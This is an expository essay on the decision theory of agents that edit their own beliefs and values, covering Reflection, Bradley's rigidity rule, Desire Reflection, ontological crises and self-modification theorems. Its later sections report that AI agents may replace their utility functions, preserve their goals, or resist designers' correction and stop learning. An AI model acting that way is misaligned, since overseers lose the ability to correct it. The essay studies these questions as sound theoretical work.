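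*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) shows that the betting argument also depends on what agents know about themselves. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that a coin will land heads. If it does, she will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 1/2. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Reflection.

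A bookmaker who knows this buys a ticket from her today for 50 cents that pays $1 on heads. Tomorrow, she posts the price at which she will buy or sell such tickets. If the price is $1, the coin has landed heads, and the bookmaker collects $1 on the ticket. If it is still 50 cents, the coin has landed tails, and the bookmaker sells her two worthless tickets for $1 in total. Either way, the bookmaker makes 50 cents.

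She could avoid losing money by noticing that she is about to post a price of 50 cents and concluding that the coin landed tails. If she knows her own credences, failing to conclude this is plainly a mistake. If she doesn't know them, she can infer them from the price she posts, provided she knows that her prices reliably match her credences. She can then correct her credence in heads to zero. So she either stops violating Reflection as soon as she acts, or she keeps losing money.

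If the bookmaker has to fix all the offers in advance, without responding to anything the agent does, an agent that can't read its own credences no longer loses. Zollman and Dorst find that one that knows its credences and violates Reflection still does. The agent that can't read its credences would even prefer to let its future self make its decisions, because that self will either know that the coin landed heads or have the same credences as the agent has now. Violations of this kind can last only if something obscures the link between credences and actions, such as random noise in how people act on their credences. This is a plausible account of human beings, but it offers little help to an agent that edits its own credences, since an agent that can rewrite them can presumably read them too.

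### When breaking the rule pays

Maher also shows that, other things being equal, an agent can't raise its expected utility by choosing a change of credence that violates Reflection over one that satisfies it. This is because the agent expects the change that violates Reflection to lead it to worse choices, or at best equally good ones.

Other things are equal only if the change brings no reward of its own, gives the agent no information that it couldn't otherwise get, and doesn't affect or provide evidence about the facts it will later bet on. Maher gives examples in which these conditions fail. If a superior being grants eternal bliss to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly, it makes sense to take a drug that produces this certainty. Or suppose a friend is right about a coin 90 percent of the time but is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. Talking to him will make you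 overconfident, but you should still do it because it will let you win the earlier bet often enough to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 dollars on average.

A belief can also help make itself true. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, imagines a reliable yoga teacher who tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose that, before hearing this, your credence in a handstand conditional on the teacher's information was 0.5. Conditionalization then requires a credence of 0.5. But your belief would be more accurate if you were certain either way. With a credence of 1 you will succeed, and with a credence of 0 you will fail, so your credence will match the outcome exactly. At 0.5, the squared penalty is 0.25 whether or not you do the handstand.

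Greaves and Wallace's theorem is consistent with this because it uses a different kind of average. That average includes a credence's score in every world the agent thinks possible, including worlds where the agent doesn't adopt that credence, and weights the scores by the agent's present credences. On this calculation, a credence of 1 in the handstand has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than 0.25, even though you know that you would be right if you adopted it. Carr concludes that one can either treat beliefs as means to accuracy and sometimes give up conditionalization, or keep conditionalization and justify it some other way.

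The first option can lead to credences that don't add up to 1. In another of Carr's examples, you will do the handstand only if your credence that you will is no higher than 0.5. The most accurate credences are then 0.5 that you will and 0 that you won't. In later work that Carr discusses, Greaves still prefers to take the effects of belief into account, and thinks that only certainty is acceptable in the original handstand case. Carr prefers to keep conditionalization, on the ground that belief should fit the world rather than change the world to fit it. The teacher's information is balanced between success and failure, and it would be odd if it supported certainty in either but nothing in between. This seems right as an account of evidence, but it doesn't give someone who wants to do a handstand any reason to stay at 0.5.

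Reflection permits a self-fulfilling rewrite. If you will be certain of success (A), you will succeed, so P₀(A | P₁(A) = 1) is 1. Maher describes a similar case, in which a drug leads you to expect a coin to land a certain way and a genie makes it land that way. Maher counts any change that satisfies Reflection as learning, by the agent's own standards, even if no evidence causes it. This would include a self-fulfilling rewrite but not the walker's, because the walker's credence has no effect on the weather.

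### Pleasant beliefs and their price

People may also want a belief because it is pleasant. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models this as a trade-off with a definite solution. An investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, and enjoys looking forward to the result before receiving it. Their well-being is the average of this anticipation, which depends on their own beliefs, and the utility they can expect under the true probabilities. Optimism makes the anticipation more pleasant but leads them to invest the wrong amount.

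The best beliefs balance these effects. If the investor moves a little credence from a bad state to a good one, the marginal gain and loss are equal when

½(u_good − u_bad) = −½ Σ π(s) u′(c(s)) Z(s) × dα/dπ̂

The left side is the extra pleasure of anticipation. The right side is the harm done when a change in the held belief π̂ changes α, the share of wealth in the risky asset. The true probability of state s is π(s), Z(s) is the risky asset's return in that state minus the safe return, and u′(c(s)) is how much a little more money would matter in that state.

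With accurate beliefs, the right-hand side is zero, because the investor has chosen the best portfolio and a tiny change to it makes almost no difference. As a small distortion grows, the pleasure rises in proportion to it, while the loss from choosing a worse portfolio rises roughly with its square. So a rational investor who would put some money in the risky asset always gains from at least a little distortion. The distortion is larger when mistakes do less harm and when hoping brings more pleasure.

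In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, everyone has the same preferences and can buy an asset that costs 0.986 and pays 1.2 with a true probability of 0.75 and 0.4 otherwise. In equilibrium, 78 percent of investors believe that the probability of the higher payoff is 0.82 and put 19 percent of their wealth into the asset. The other 22 percent believe that it is 0.38 and bet an amount equal to 67 percent of their wealth against the asset. Neither group believes the true probability, and both are equally well off by the model's measure.

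Brunnermeier and Parker intend this as a model of unconscious bias, in which people don't know that their beliefs are distorted. Once the investors have these beliefs, they update them by conditionalization. An agent that deliberately gave itself such beliefs would have to forget why it held them, because knowing their origin would give it a reason to correct them.

The investors also keep their utilities fixed. If they rescaled their utilities by state weights, they could be optimistic and still choose the right portfolio. But the good result would matter less to them in the same proportion as they thought it more likely, so its share of their expected utility would not change, and their optimism would no longer give them pleasure.

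### Changes that utilities offset

The same rescaling prevents the dealer in Lewis's argument from profiting. Suppose the walker still plans to have a credence of 0.4 in rain after a dry forecast, but also plans to count everything that happens in the rain 3/8 as much as before, relative to what happens in dry weather. The slip is then worth 0.4 × 3/8 / (0.4 × 3/8 + 0.6) = 0.2 of its face value, or $20. The walker won't pay $40 to buy it back, and a dealer who has already made the first two trades loses $11 if the walker buys it back for $20. The dealer could predict the walker's new credence perfectly and still not profit from it, because what the walker will pay also depends on its utilities.

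The accuracy argument still counts against the new credence, since 0.4 is less accurate than 0.2 by the walker's old credences. But that argument concerns only the belief, and the walker makes the same choices as if it had conditionalized. The betting argument is a reason to avoid a change of credence that the dealer can foresee and that nothing offsets, but not one that a change of utilities offsets completely.

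The dealer can also profit from an agent that obeys conditionalization. Suppose the walker learns nothing and keeps its credence of 0.6 in rain, but changes its utilities so that everything in dry weather counts six times as much. It then values the slip that pays $1 if it rains at 20 cents instead of 60, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 6) = 0.2. The dealer can therefore make the same morning and afternoon trades as when the walker changed its mind about the weather.

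## Rules for changing values, and for changing both together

An agent can also lose money by changing only its utilities, so a rule for changing beliefs isn't enough to keep its decisions consistent over time. Philosophers have looked for a rule for changing values as well. The most developed proposal starts from a more general rule for beliefs.

### Keeping conditional attitudes fixed

Conditionalization applies when an agent becomes certain of something, but evidence often only makes an agent more confident. Suppose the walker half-hears the forecast through a wall and ends up 80 percent sure that it was dry. The walker's credence in rain is 0.2 given a dry forecast and about 0.93 given any other. Jeffrey's rule keeps these two conditional credences and changes only their weights, so the new credence in rain is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.93, or about 0.35. In general,

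P′(B) = Σ P(B | Aᵢ) P′(Aᵢ)

where exactly one of the propositions A₁, A₂ and so on must be true. Such a set is a partition. The requirement that the credences conditional on each Aᵢ stay the same is known as rigidity. Conditionalization is the special case in which one Aᵢ gets a credence of 1.

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, extends the rule to desirabilities. ("Kinematics" was Jeffrey's word for the way a change in some attitudes carries over to the rest.) Bradley first defines how desirable X is on the supposition that A is true:

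V(X | A) = V(X and A) − V(A) + V(T)

Bradley suggests giving T, the proposition that is bound to be true, a desirability of zero because it is never news. The desirability of a sunny picnic is then the desirability of sun plus the desirability of a picnic given sun. Someone going to a dinner party might prefer to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. If they learn that the hosts are serving fish, they should prefer white outright.

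Bradley's rule keeps these conditional desirabilities fixed as well as the conditional credences. The new desirability of any prospect X is

V′(X) = Σ P′(Aᵢ | X) [V(X and Aᵢ) + V′(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)]

So if Aᵢ becomes more or less desirable by some amount, every more specific prospect that includes Aᵢ changes by the same amount.

Bradley is mainly interested in changes of desire that begin with a change of belief. But the formula takes the new desirabilities of the Aᵢ as inputs, and these could equally come from a change of taste. Suppose a café will bring an agent either coffee or tea, with either a croissant or toast, and the agent gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Coffee has a desirability of 4 and tea −4. The agent then goes off coffee, which drops to −1, while tea rises to 1. (The two must still average zero, the desirability of T.)

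| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee with a croissant | 7 | 2 |
| Coffee with toast | 1 | −4 |
| Tea with a croissant | −2 | 3 |
| Tea with toast | −6 | −1 |
| A croissant, with either drink | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both coffee breakfasts lose 5 and both tea breakfasts gain 5. A croissant is still better than toast by 6 with coffee and by 4 with tea, and news of a croissant is as welcome as before. If the café usually served croissants with coffee, the news would now be less welcome, because it would be a sign of coffee. But the agent used to prefer coffee with toast to tea with a croissant, and now that preference is reversed.

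A change of belief instead shifts the numbers for both drinks by the same amount. Suppose the agent still likes coffee but hears that the café will probably serve it, so its credence in coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Bradley subtracts from both drinks the amount by which the agent's prospects have improved, which is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Coffee falls from 4 to 2 and tea from −4 to −6. Coffee is still better than tea by 8, but its number is lower because getting it would be less of a pleasant surprise.

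Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker drew a puzzle from this, and Jeffrey wrote *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977) in response. If the agent decides to order coffee and is certain to get it, the desirability of coffee falls to zero, the same as T. The agent then seems to have no reason to do what it has just decided to do. Jeffrey answers, in a passage Bradley quotes, that the agent is indifferent only because it is already carrying out the decision. As long as there is any doubt that it will get coffee, the desirability of coffee stays 8 above that of tea.

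### What the rigidity rule allows and forbids

The rule determines how a change to some of an agent's attitudes affects the others, but not which changes to make. The walker that lowers its credence in rain to 0.2 for no reason can still obey Jeffrey's rule on the partition of rain and no rain, by leaving its credences conditional on each unchanged.

Conditional attitudes aren't always the right things to keep fixed either. In one of Bradley's examples, you learn that someone will take the bus to an appointment. You might infer that they know the bus is reliable, and so lower your credence that they will be late if they take it. Conditional desires can change for similar reasons. If the agent in the café came to like coffee less because it became more sensitive to bitterness, a sweet croissant might now improve coffee by more than 6. For such reasons, *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*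 (Bradley 2005) treats conditioning methods as tools of judgement, not as valid rules of inference.

The agent could allow for the bitterness by using a finer partition, in which each of the four breakfasts is a separate Aᵢ. But if the partition is fine enough, almost any change obeys the rule. When each Aᵢ is a complete description of the world, the conditional attitudes have nothing left to vary over. The agent can then change its credences and desirabilities as it likes, as long as it doesn't raise any credence from zero and the desirabilities still average to the desirability of T.

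With a coarse partition, however, the rule forbids some harmless changes. State weights preserved every choice the walker could make between acts, but in the rain they widened the gap in desirability between being wet and being dry but encumbered from 5 to 30. This broke the rule, because the walker's desirabilities conditional on rain were not rigid. If the walker had changed only its credence, it would have obeyed the rule and still switched to the dry ticket, so the rule doesn't protect the agent's choices.

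State weights also cast doubt on part of Bradley's case for the rule. Bradley offers a theorem that, for agents with unbounded desirabilities, the rule follows if the agent's preferences on the supposition of each Aᵢ keep their order. State weights keep the order of everything that could happen in the rain, and of everything that could happen in the dry, but they break the rule because they widen the differences in desirability in one and not the other. The argument therefore needs a further assumption that the scale of the agent's desires doesn't vary between the Aᵢ, the same assumption that choices between acts can't test in Savage's theory.

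### New values that serve the old ones

Bradley's formula takes the new taste as given. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh 1993) proposes a test for whether to acquire it. A set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not better satisfy the original preferences. This test is a more precise version of MacIntosh's earlier advice to the leader who hates harm.

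MacIntosh illustrates the test with marbles. You have none and want as many as possible. Someone with plenty is tired of guarding them and offers you five if you come to want exactly five, and nothing otherwise. Wanting as many as possible therefore fails the test, and you should make yourself want exactly five. In a second case, you get the five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, so you would own five and wish you had none.

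MacIntosh thinks you should accept this second offer too, because you have only your present preferences to go by when you decide whether to change. Suppose you want to spend your money on films and know that at fifty you will wish you had bought a house. If you treated both preferences as present ones, you would prefer the films to the house and the house to the films, and you couldn't act on that. This counts against the objection that rational agents also have to serve their later preferences.

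Another objection is that nothing can satisfy a preference you no longer have. MacIntosh answers that people buy life insurance for the sake of their families, although they will be dead and have no preferences when it pays out. If a preference counted only while someone held it, buying the insurance would make no sense.

The insurance example shows that you can care now about something you won't care about when it happens, but not that your later frustration is unimportant. If you mind the prospect of being surrounded by marbles you'll hate, you can count that against the change. MacIntosh's theory allows this because minding it is a present preference. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the agent cares about its future self, and the test gives no reason to care.

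A third objection is that someone with different values would be a different person, so the marbles would go to somebody else. MacIntosh replies that people by nature change in response to reasons. On this view, someone who changes their values because doing so serves their earlier values remains the same person, much as someone who changes a belief in response to evidence does. They might not remain the same person if forced brainwashing produced the same change. Even Christ could adopt the values of Dr. Strangelove to deter an attack and still be Christ. Whether a person survives a change in values would then depend on why the values changed, not on how much. Someone could also come to value almost anything through a series of steps and still be the same person, as long as each step served the values they had just before it.

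### Expecting to want something else

Arntzenius proposes a rule that looks forward. The singer Édith Piaf regretted nothing, and Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, suggests that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. Write D₁(X) for how desirable X is to an agent now, D₂(X) for how desirable it will be later, and E₁ for the agent's present expectation. Desire Reflection requires that

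D₁(X) = E₁(D₂(X))

The principle allows tastes to change. You can prefer bananas to oranges today and know that tomorrow you will prefer oranges. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

Breaking the rule can cost you money. Suppose a stall brings you orange juice every morning. Today you would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead in two days, and you know that tomorrow you will be willing to pay 10 cents to switch back. If you do both, you lose 20 cents and get the juice anyway. Arntzenius admits you could foresee this and refuse the first trade, as Maher's drinker could refuse the first bet, but he still finds such a pattern of desires deeply worrying.

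Desire Reflection is much too strong a rule for an agent that plans to change its own values. The leader who decides to become willing to retaliate hates retaliation now and expects to prefer it later, but Desire Reflection would require the leader to prefer it already. Similarly, Reflection required a walker that was certain it would edit its credence in rain to hold the edited credence already. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker rule, which forbids agents to violate Desire Reflection merely by conditionalizing on evidence. If a friend with your initial beliefs and utilities learned something and could tell you only what to do, not what they had learned, you should take the advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as that friend.

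Even the weaker rule is controversial. Arntzenius uses it against evidential decision theory, in an example where Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time has put $10 in A if it predicted she would take only A, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = $2. Mary will later see what was in the boxes while she is unsure which option she chose. Whatever she sees, taking both will then look better by $1, and she knows this in advance.

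The 2008 online post *Desire Reflection* replies that the same thing can happen when nobody has done anything wrong. In its example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket she has a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000, and without one she has a 0.01 percent chance because of a clerical error. She buys a ticket, later forgets whether she did, and then learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she hopes that she didn't buy a ticket, because she would be a dollar richer. She could foresee this and was still right to buy the ticket.

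Mary's hope is reasonable as a preference about news, but she would be wrong to regret buying the ticket. If she won, she almost certainly won because she bought it, and without it she would have had nothing. Causal decision theory therefore doesn't lead her to regret a winning ticket. This fits Arntzenius's finding that the causal theory satisfies the weaker rule if the agent's descriptions of its causal situation are detailed enough. But the rule is then plausible for only one of the two kinds of desire.

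The post also shows that a different version of the principle survives the lottery:

D₁(X | D₂(X) = x) = x

Not having bought a ticket will be worth $1,000 to Mary only if she wins. Winning without having bought a ticket is worth $1,000 to her now, so her current and future desires match. Like the corresponding principle for beliefs, this version is plausible only for agents that expect to change their desires in response to evidence, and it gives no guidance on changes of taste.

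Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a principle that does cover such changes. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be no worse placed to judge, you should have that preference now. This explains why someone might stay in to write a paper after realizing they will be glad tomorrow that they did. But a fourteen-year-old could use it to justify having a child. She knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Her later preference would be reasonable and involve no mistake about the facts, yet it seems a bad reason to have a child at fourteen. If she waited, she would be glad of that too. Either way, she would be glad because of attachments that her choice created and that she doesn't have when she chooses. An agent that edits its values can create its later approval even more directly.

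### A link between desire and belief

Another way to constrain an agent's values is to tie them to its beliefs about what is good. In 1988 David Lewis examined a simple version of this idea, on which a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes that A would be good. If G is the proposition that A would be good, and desirabilities run from 0 to 1, the agent must satisfy

V(A) = P(G)

Lewis argued that no agent can keep to this while it learns by conditionalization, apart from trivial cases. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out the argument. Lewis assumed that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. If V(A) stays the same when the agent learns A, then P(G) must also stay the same, so the agent's credence in G has to be independent of A:

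P(G | A) = P(G)

This independence can hold at first and then fail. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of A and G, and considers them independent. It then learns that at least one of them is true. Three of the four combinations remain, each with a credence of 1/3, so P(G) is now 2/3 while P(G | A) is still 1/2. The agent satisfied the rule at first and responded correctly to the evidence, but it now violates the rule.

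*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Lewis's assumption. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition's desirability moves towards that of T as the agent becomes more certain of it, as happened with the coffee. Lewis thought that those who tie desire to belief must accept the assumption anyway, because a complete description of a possible world would include which things are good there. The agent's own opinions about goodness could then not affect how good it judged that world to be. But his argument requires propositions that describe their own goodness. Richard Bradley and Christian List avoid these by separating facts from evaluations of them, so that "rain would be good" is a proposition but "it would be good if rain were good" need not be.

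However, the simple rule also fails because it can require a credence above 1, the maximum. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The rule then requires your credence that saving both would be good to be close to 2. Switching to causal decision theory doesn't help, because saving both also does about twice as much good.

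Broome's alternative allows for degrees of goodness. On this proposal, the desirability of A is the amount of good that the agent expects if A is true:

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

This can handle Ann and Bob, and it follows from Jeffrey's theory. But it creates a new difficulty. Learning A leaves every credence conditional on A unchanged, so the right-hand side should stay the same, while V(A) moves towards V(T). *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* solves this by having the agent change which worlds it counts as good to a given degree. Once coffee is certain, for example, the worlds with coffee no longer count as better than expected. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) had similarly suggested that what "good" picks out depends partly on the agent's own attitudes.

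These replies preserve a link between desire and belief, but only by letting the meaning of one side change whenever the agent learns something. An agent that wanted its values to obey some attractive formula would need to check both that the formula holds when it changes its values and that it will still hold after the next piece of evidence.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

The rules so far assume that the agent considers the same possibilities before and after the change. But an agent that aims to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) looks for a systematic way to carry a utility function over to the new model.

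De Blanc's method uses a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and approximately if their structures are nearly the same.

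To find such a map, de Blanc also uses a second one, φ⁻¹, which goes from the old model to the new. For each action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of the action there and translate the prediction back, and get about the same answer as if it had used the new model directly:

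φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe. A computer search finds the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map the search found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would now assign a utility of 1 to that position and about 0.5 to the middle one.

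Ignoring labels can cause trouble when a model has symmetries. Suppose an agent knows of two rooms that look alike and are joined by a door, and it wants to be in one of them because a friend once lived there. If the agent's model has no other features and the new model is a perfect copy, swapping the rooms gives as good a match as not swapping them, so the structure doesn't determine which room the agent should want to be in. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, since it covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and is too slow for large models.

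### Learning before or after the change

De Blanc's condition compares two routes that should lead to the same prediction. A similar condition seems natural for an agent that changes its own beliefs and values. The result should be the same whether the agent makes the change before or after it learns something. This condition also addresses the problem that Lewis found. If the walker plans to edit its credences at noon, and the forecast might come at eleven or at one, its opinions that evening shouldn't depend on when the forecast came.

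Fixed state weights pass this test. If the agent multiplies its credence in each state s by f(s) and also learns that the true state is in E, it ends up, in either order, with

P′(s | E) = P(s) f(s) / Σ P(t) f(t), summed over the states t in E

Suppose the agent's credences in three states are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weights are 1, 2 and 4. If it reweights its credences first, they become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and ruling out the third state then leaves 0.5 for each of the others. If it rules out the third state first, its credences become 2/3 and 1/3, and reweighting changes them to 0.5 each. Evidence doesn't change the utility of an outcome in a given state, so the agent can divide its utilities by the weights before or after learning.

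An agent that wants to be more open-minded might instead average its credences with a uniform distribution, which treats all the remaining states as equally likely. This fails the test:

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credences | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After averaging | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.217 |
| After averaging, then ruling out the third | 0.596 | 0.404 | 0 |
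| After ruling out the third | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| After ruling out the third, then averaging | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0 |

The results differ because the original credences gave the first two states a combined probability of 0.9, while the uniform distribution gave them only 0.667. When the third state turns out to be false, the original credences should therefore get more of the weight, about 57 percent. An agent that averages first and then conditionalizes gives them this weight automatically, while one that conditionalizes first and then averages still gives them half.

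Statisticians who study how to pool several people's opinions have a parallel condition, called external Bayesianity. It requires a group to reach the same view whether its members pool their opinions and then update on shared evidence, or update first and then pool. Ordinary averaging fails this condition too. Geometric averaging, which multiplies the credences together, takes a root and rescales, satisfies it if the weights on the members' opinions add up to 1. If the agent above had averaged its credences with the uniform distribution in this way, its credence in the first state would have been about 0.586 whether it averaged or updated first.

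A change can pass the test and still alter an agent's other choices. The homeowner's local change, for example, amounts to multiplying the odds of a flood by 4/19 and raising the loss from an uninsured flood. A warning that doubles the odds has the same effect whether it comes before or after the change, and it doesn't affect the loss. The whole change therefore passes, but the homeowner turns down the flood bet that it used to take.

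A change of values alone passes this test even more easily, because it sets no new credence that the evidence could alter. The walker that came to care more about dry weather would end up with the same credences and utilities whether it heard the forecast before or after the change, but the dealer could still profit from the walker.

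## Whether the agent would approve of what it becomes

A walker that expected to meet the dealer would not have agreed to start caring more about dry weather, because it could have foreseen the loss. This suggests another requirement, that an agent should change itself only if it approves of the change beforehand. It should judge the change by the credences and utilities it has before the change, taking into account every decision it expects to face afterwards.

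MacIntosh's test applied this idea to preferences. To apply it to beliefs as well, the agent can go through each decision D that it might face and compare what it would choose without the change to what it would choose with it. The expected cost of the change is

Σ P(D) × [EU(choice in D without the change) − EU(choice in D with it)], summed over D

Both P and EU come from the agent's present credences and utilities. No term can be negative, because the choice it would make without the change is already the best one by those standards. (This assumes that changing doesn't affect which decisions the agent faces or what its options lead to.)

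The walker values the rain ticket at 0.6 and the dry ticket at 0.4. If it thinks there is a 1/2 chance that someone will offer it the tickets, the rewrite that makes it take the dry one has an expected loss of 0.1. The homeowner who lowers its credence in a flood to 0.05 will turn down a bet worth 1.2. If it has a 1/10 chance of being offered that bet, the change has an expected loss of 0.12.

An equivalence transformation does the agent no harm, and neither does a local change if the agent is certain it will never face a decision on which its old and new outlooks disagree. Bradley's rigidity rule handles both cases worse, since it forbids state weights and permits the walker's edit.

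### Keeping the same goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its utility function, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its later self wants it too. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) turns a version of this argument into a proof.

In Hibbard's model, a policy π takes the history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and gives both an action a′ and the policy π′ that will make the next choice. The value of a policy is

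v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility the agent gets at this step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the utility of later steps. The last term is an average over what the agent might observe after taking action a′. The agent evaluates every step with its present utility function u, regardless of what π′ would pursue.

The original policy picks the best combination of action and next policy after every observation, so no other policy can do strictly better after any of them. Handing over to another policy therefore can't be strictly better than keeping the original. Hibbard concludes that the agent never replaces its policy, provided that it changes only for a strict improvement and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.

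The same reasoning still allows an agent to approve of improving its beliefs by learning from evidence. Hibbard argues that an agent can't evaluate a better model of the world by looking forward with its existing model, and has to learn the better model by looking back at what it has observed. A walker whose credence in rain is 0.6 can therefore approve in advance of a plan to learn from forecasts. But it can't approve of moving to 0.2 without seeing a forecast unless it gets something in return, because it expects a self with a credence of 0.2 to choose worse tickets, even if every meteorologist would say 0.2. The agent therefore counts an unprompted change of belief as a loss, whether or not the new belief is closer to the truth.

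### Three ways to evaluate a future self

Hibbard's agent judges the future by its present utility function, but someone could build an agent that doesn't. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs. In one example, a program plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

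Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program earns an average reward of 0.5 per move while trying to win and 0.1 once it stops trying. From the next move onwards, the three designs evaluate the replacement as follows.

| How the program evaluates the future | Keeps its utility function | Replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant: by its present utility function, assuming it will go on choosing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
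| Realistic: by its present utility function, allowing for how it will really choose | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic program makes the replacement because no alternative gives it more than a utility of 1 at every step. The ignorant program is indifferent, so it might make the replacement by accident. Only the realistic program has a reason to refuse, since it predicts that its later self would play badly.

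Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the agent's original utility function. This improves on Hibbard's result, which relied on the agent staying as it is whenever a change would make no difference. That rule would keep even an ignorant agent from changing, but only because staying the same is the default.

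A realistic agent can still adopt a policy that would choose badly in situations its own actions rule out. For example, a walker that has decided never to visit the café where people hand out tickets loses nothing by becoming an agent that would pick the wrong ticket there.

The theorem assumes that what the agent observes depends on its outward actions and not on how it has modified itself. This excludes most of the cases in which agents had a reason to change. If the enemy of the leader who hates harm were equally likely to attack whether or not the leader would retaliate, becoming willing to retaliate could only add to the harm. But when the chance of an attack depends on the leader's disposition, the same realistic calculation favours replacing the leader's original values, even though it still uses those values to judge the outcomes.

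The agent's approval is also no help when its present values are bad, because approval shows only that a change serves those values. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose designers gave it the wrong utility function will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is meant to change as it learns what people want, the agent will try to make itself stop learning. It may also remove its habit of exploring unfamiliar options if exploring lowers its expected utility in the short run.

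### When the agent makes small mistakes

A realistic agent has to find the best action at every step for the theorem to hold. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this requirement. They consider an agent whose choice at the start has an expected utility within some small amount ε of the best available. They prove that if it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards, measured from that step, can be as large as

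min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility the agent could ever get, and so the most it could lose. The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts future losses. At the start, it counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent that overlooks losses smaller than ε can accept a policy that will do great damage later.

With γ at 0.9, the agent can get at most 10. If ε is 0.1, it might lose about 1 unit from step 23 onwards, and by step 45 it might lose everything. An agent that couldn't modify itself and always chose within 0.1 of the best would never fall more than 0.1 short of the best.

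Errors in the agent's beliefs or values do not grow in this way. Suppose the agent optimizes perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Such an agent approves only of successors that act optimally by its own slightly mistaken standards, so it passes on the mistake without enlarging it. The same is true if it discounts the future too heavily.

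These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. The agent also loses at most ε by its own reckoning, because it gives later steps less weight. That is a fair reason to say nothing has gone wrong if later utility matters less to the agent, but a poor one if the designers added discounting only to make the calculations easier.

Improbable decisions are exposed in the same way as distant ones, because the formula at the start of this section weights each loss by the agent's credence that it will face the decision. An agent that overlooks expected losses below 0.1 could approve of a change that loses it 100 units in some decision, as long as it thinks the chance of facing that decision is less than one in a thousand. If the change also lowers its estimate of that chance, the agent will approve of the next such change even more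 readily.

### Choosing a successor

An agent can approve of one change without refusing all others. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also approve of building an agent that maximizes expected utility, since the results would be good enough. A satisficer is not reflectively stable, because it doesn't insist on a successor that chooses as it does.

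An online post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, proves that only expected utility maximisers meet a condition of this sort in full generality. It starts from two axioms. The first, consequentialism, requires the agent's choice to depend only on the list of lotteries available to it. Each lottery gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes of one action. The axiom allows odd agents, such as one that always takes the first option and one that picks the option with the expected value closest to 12.

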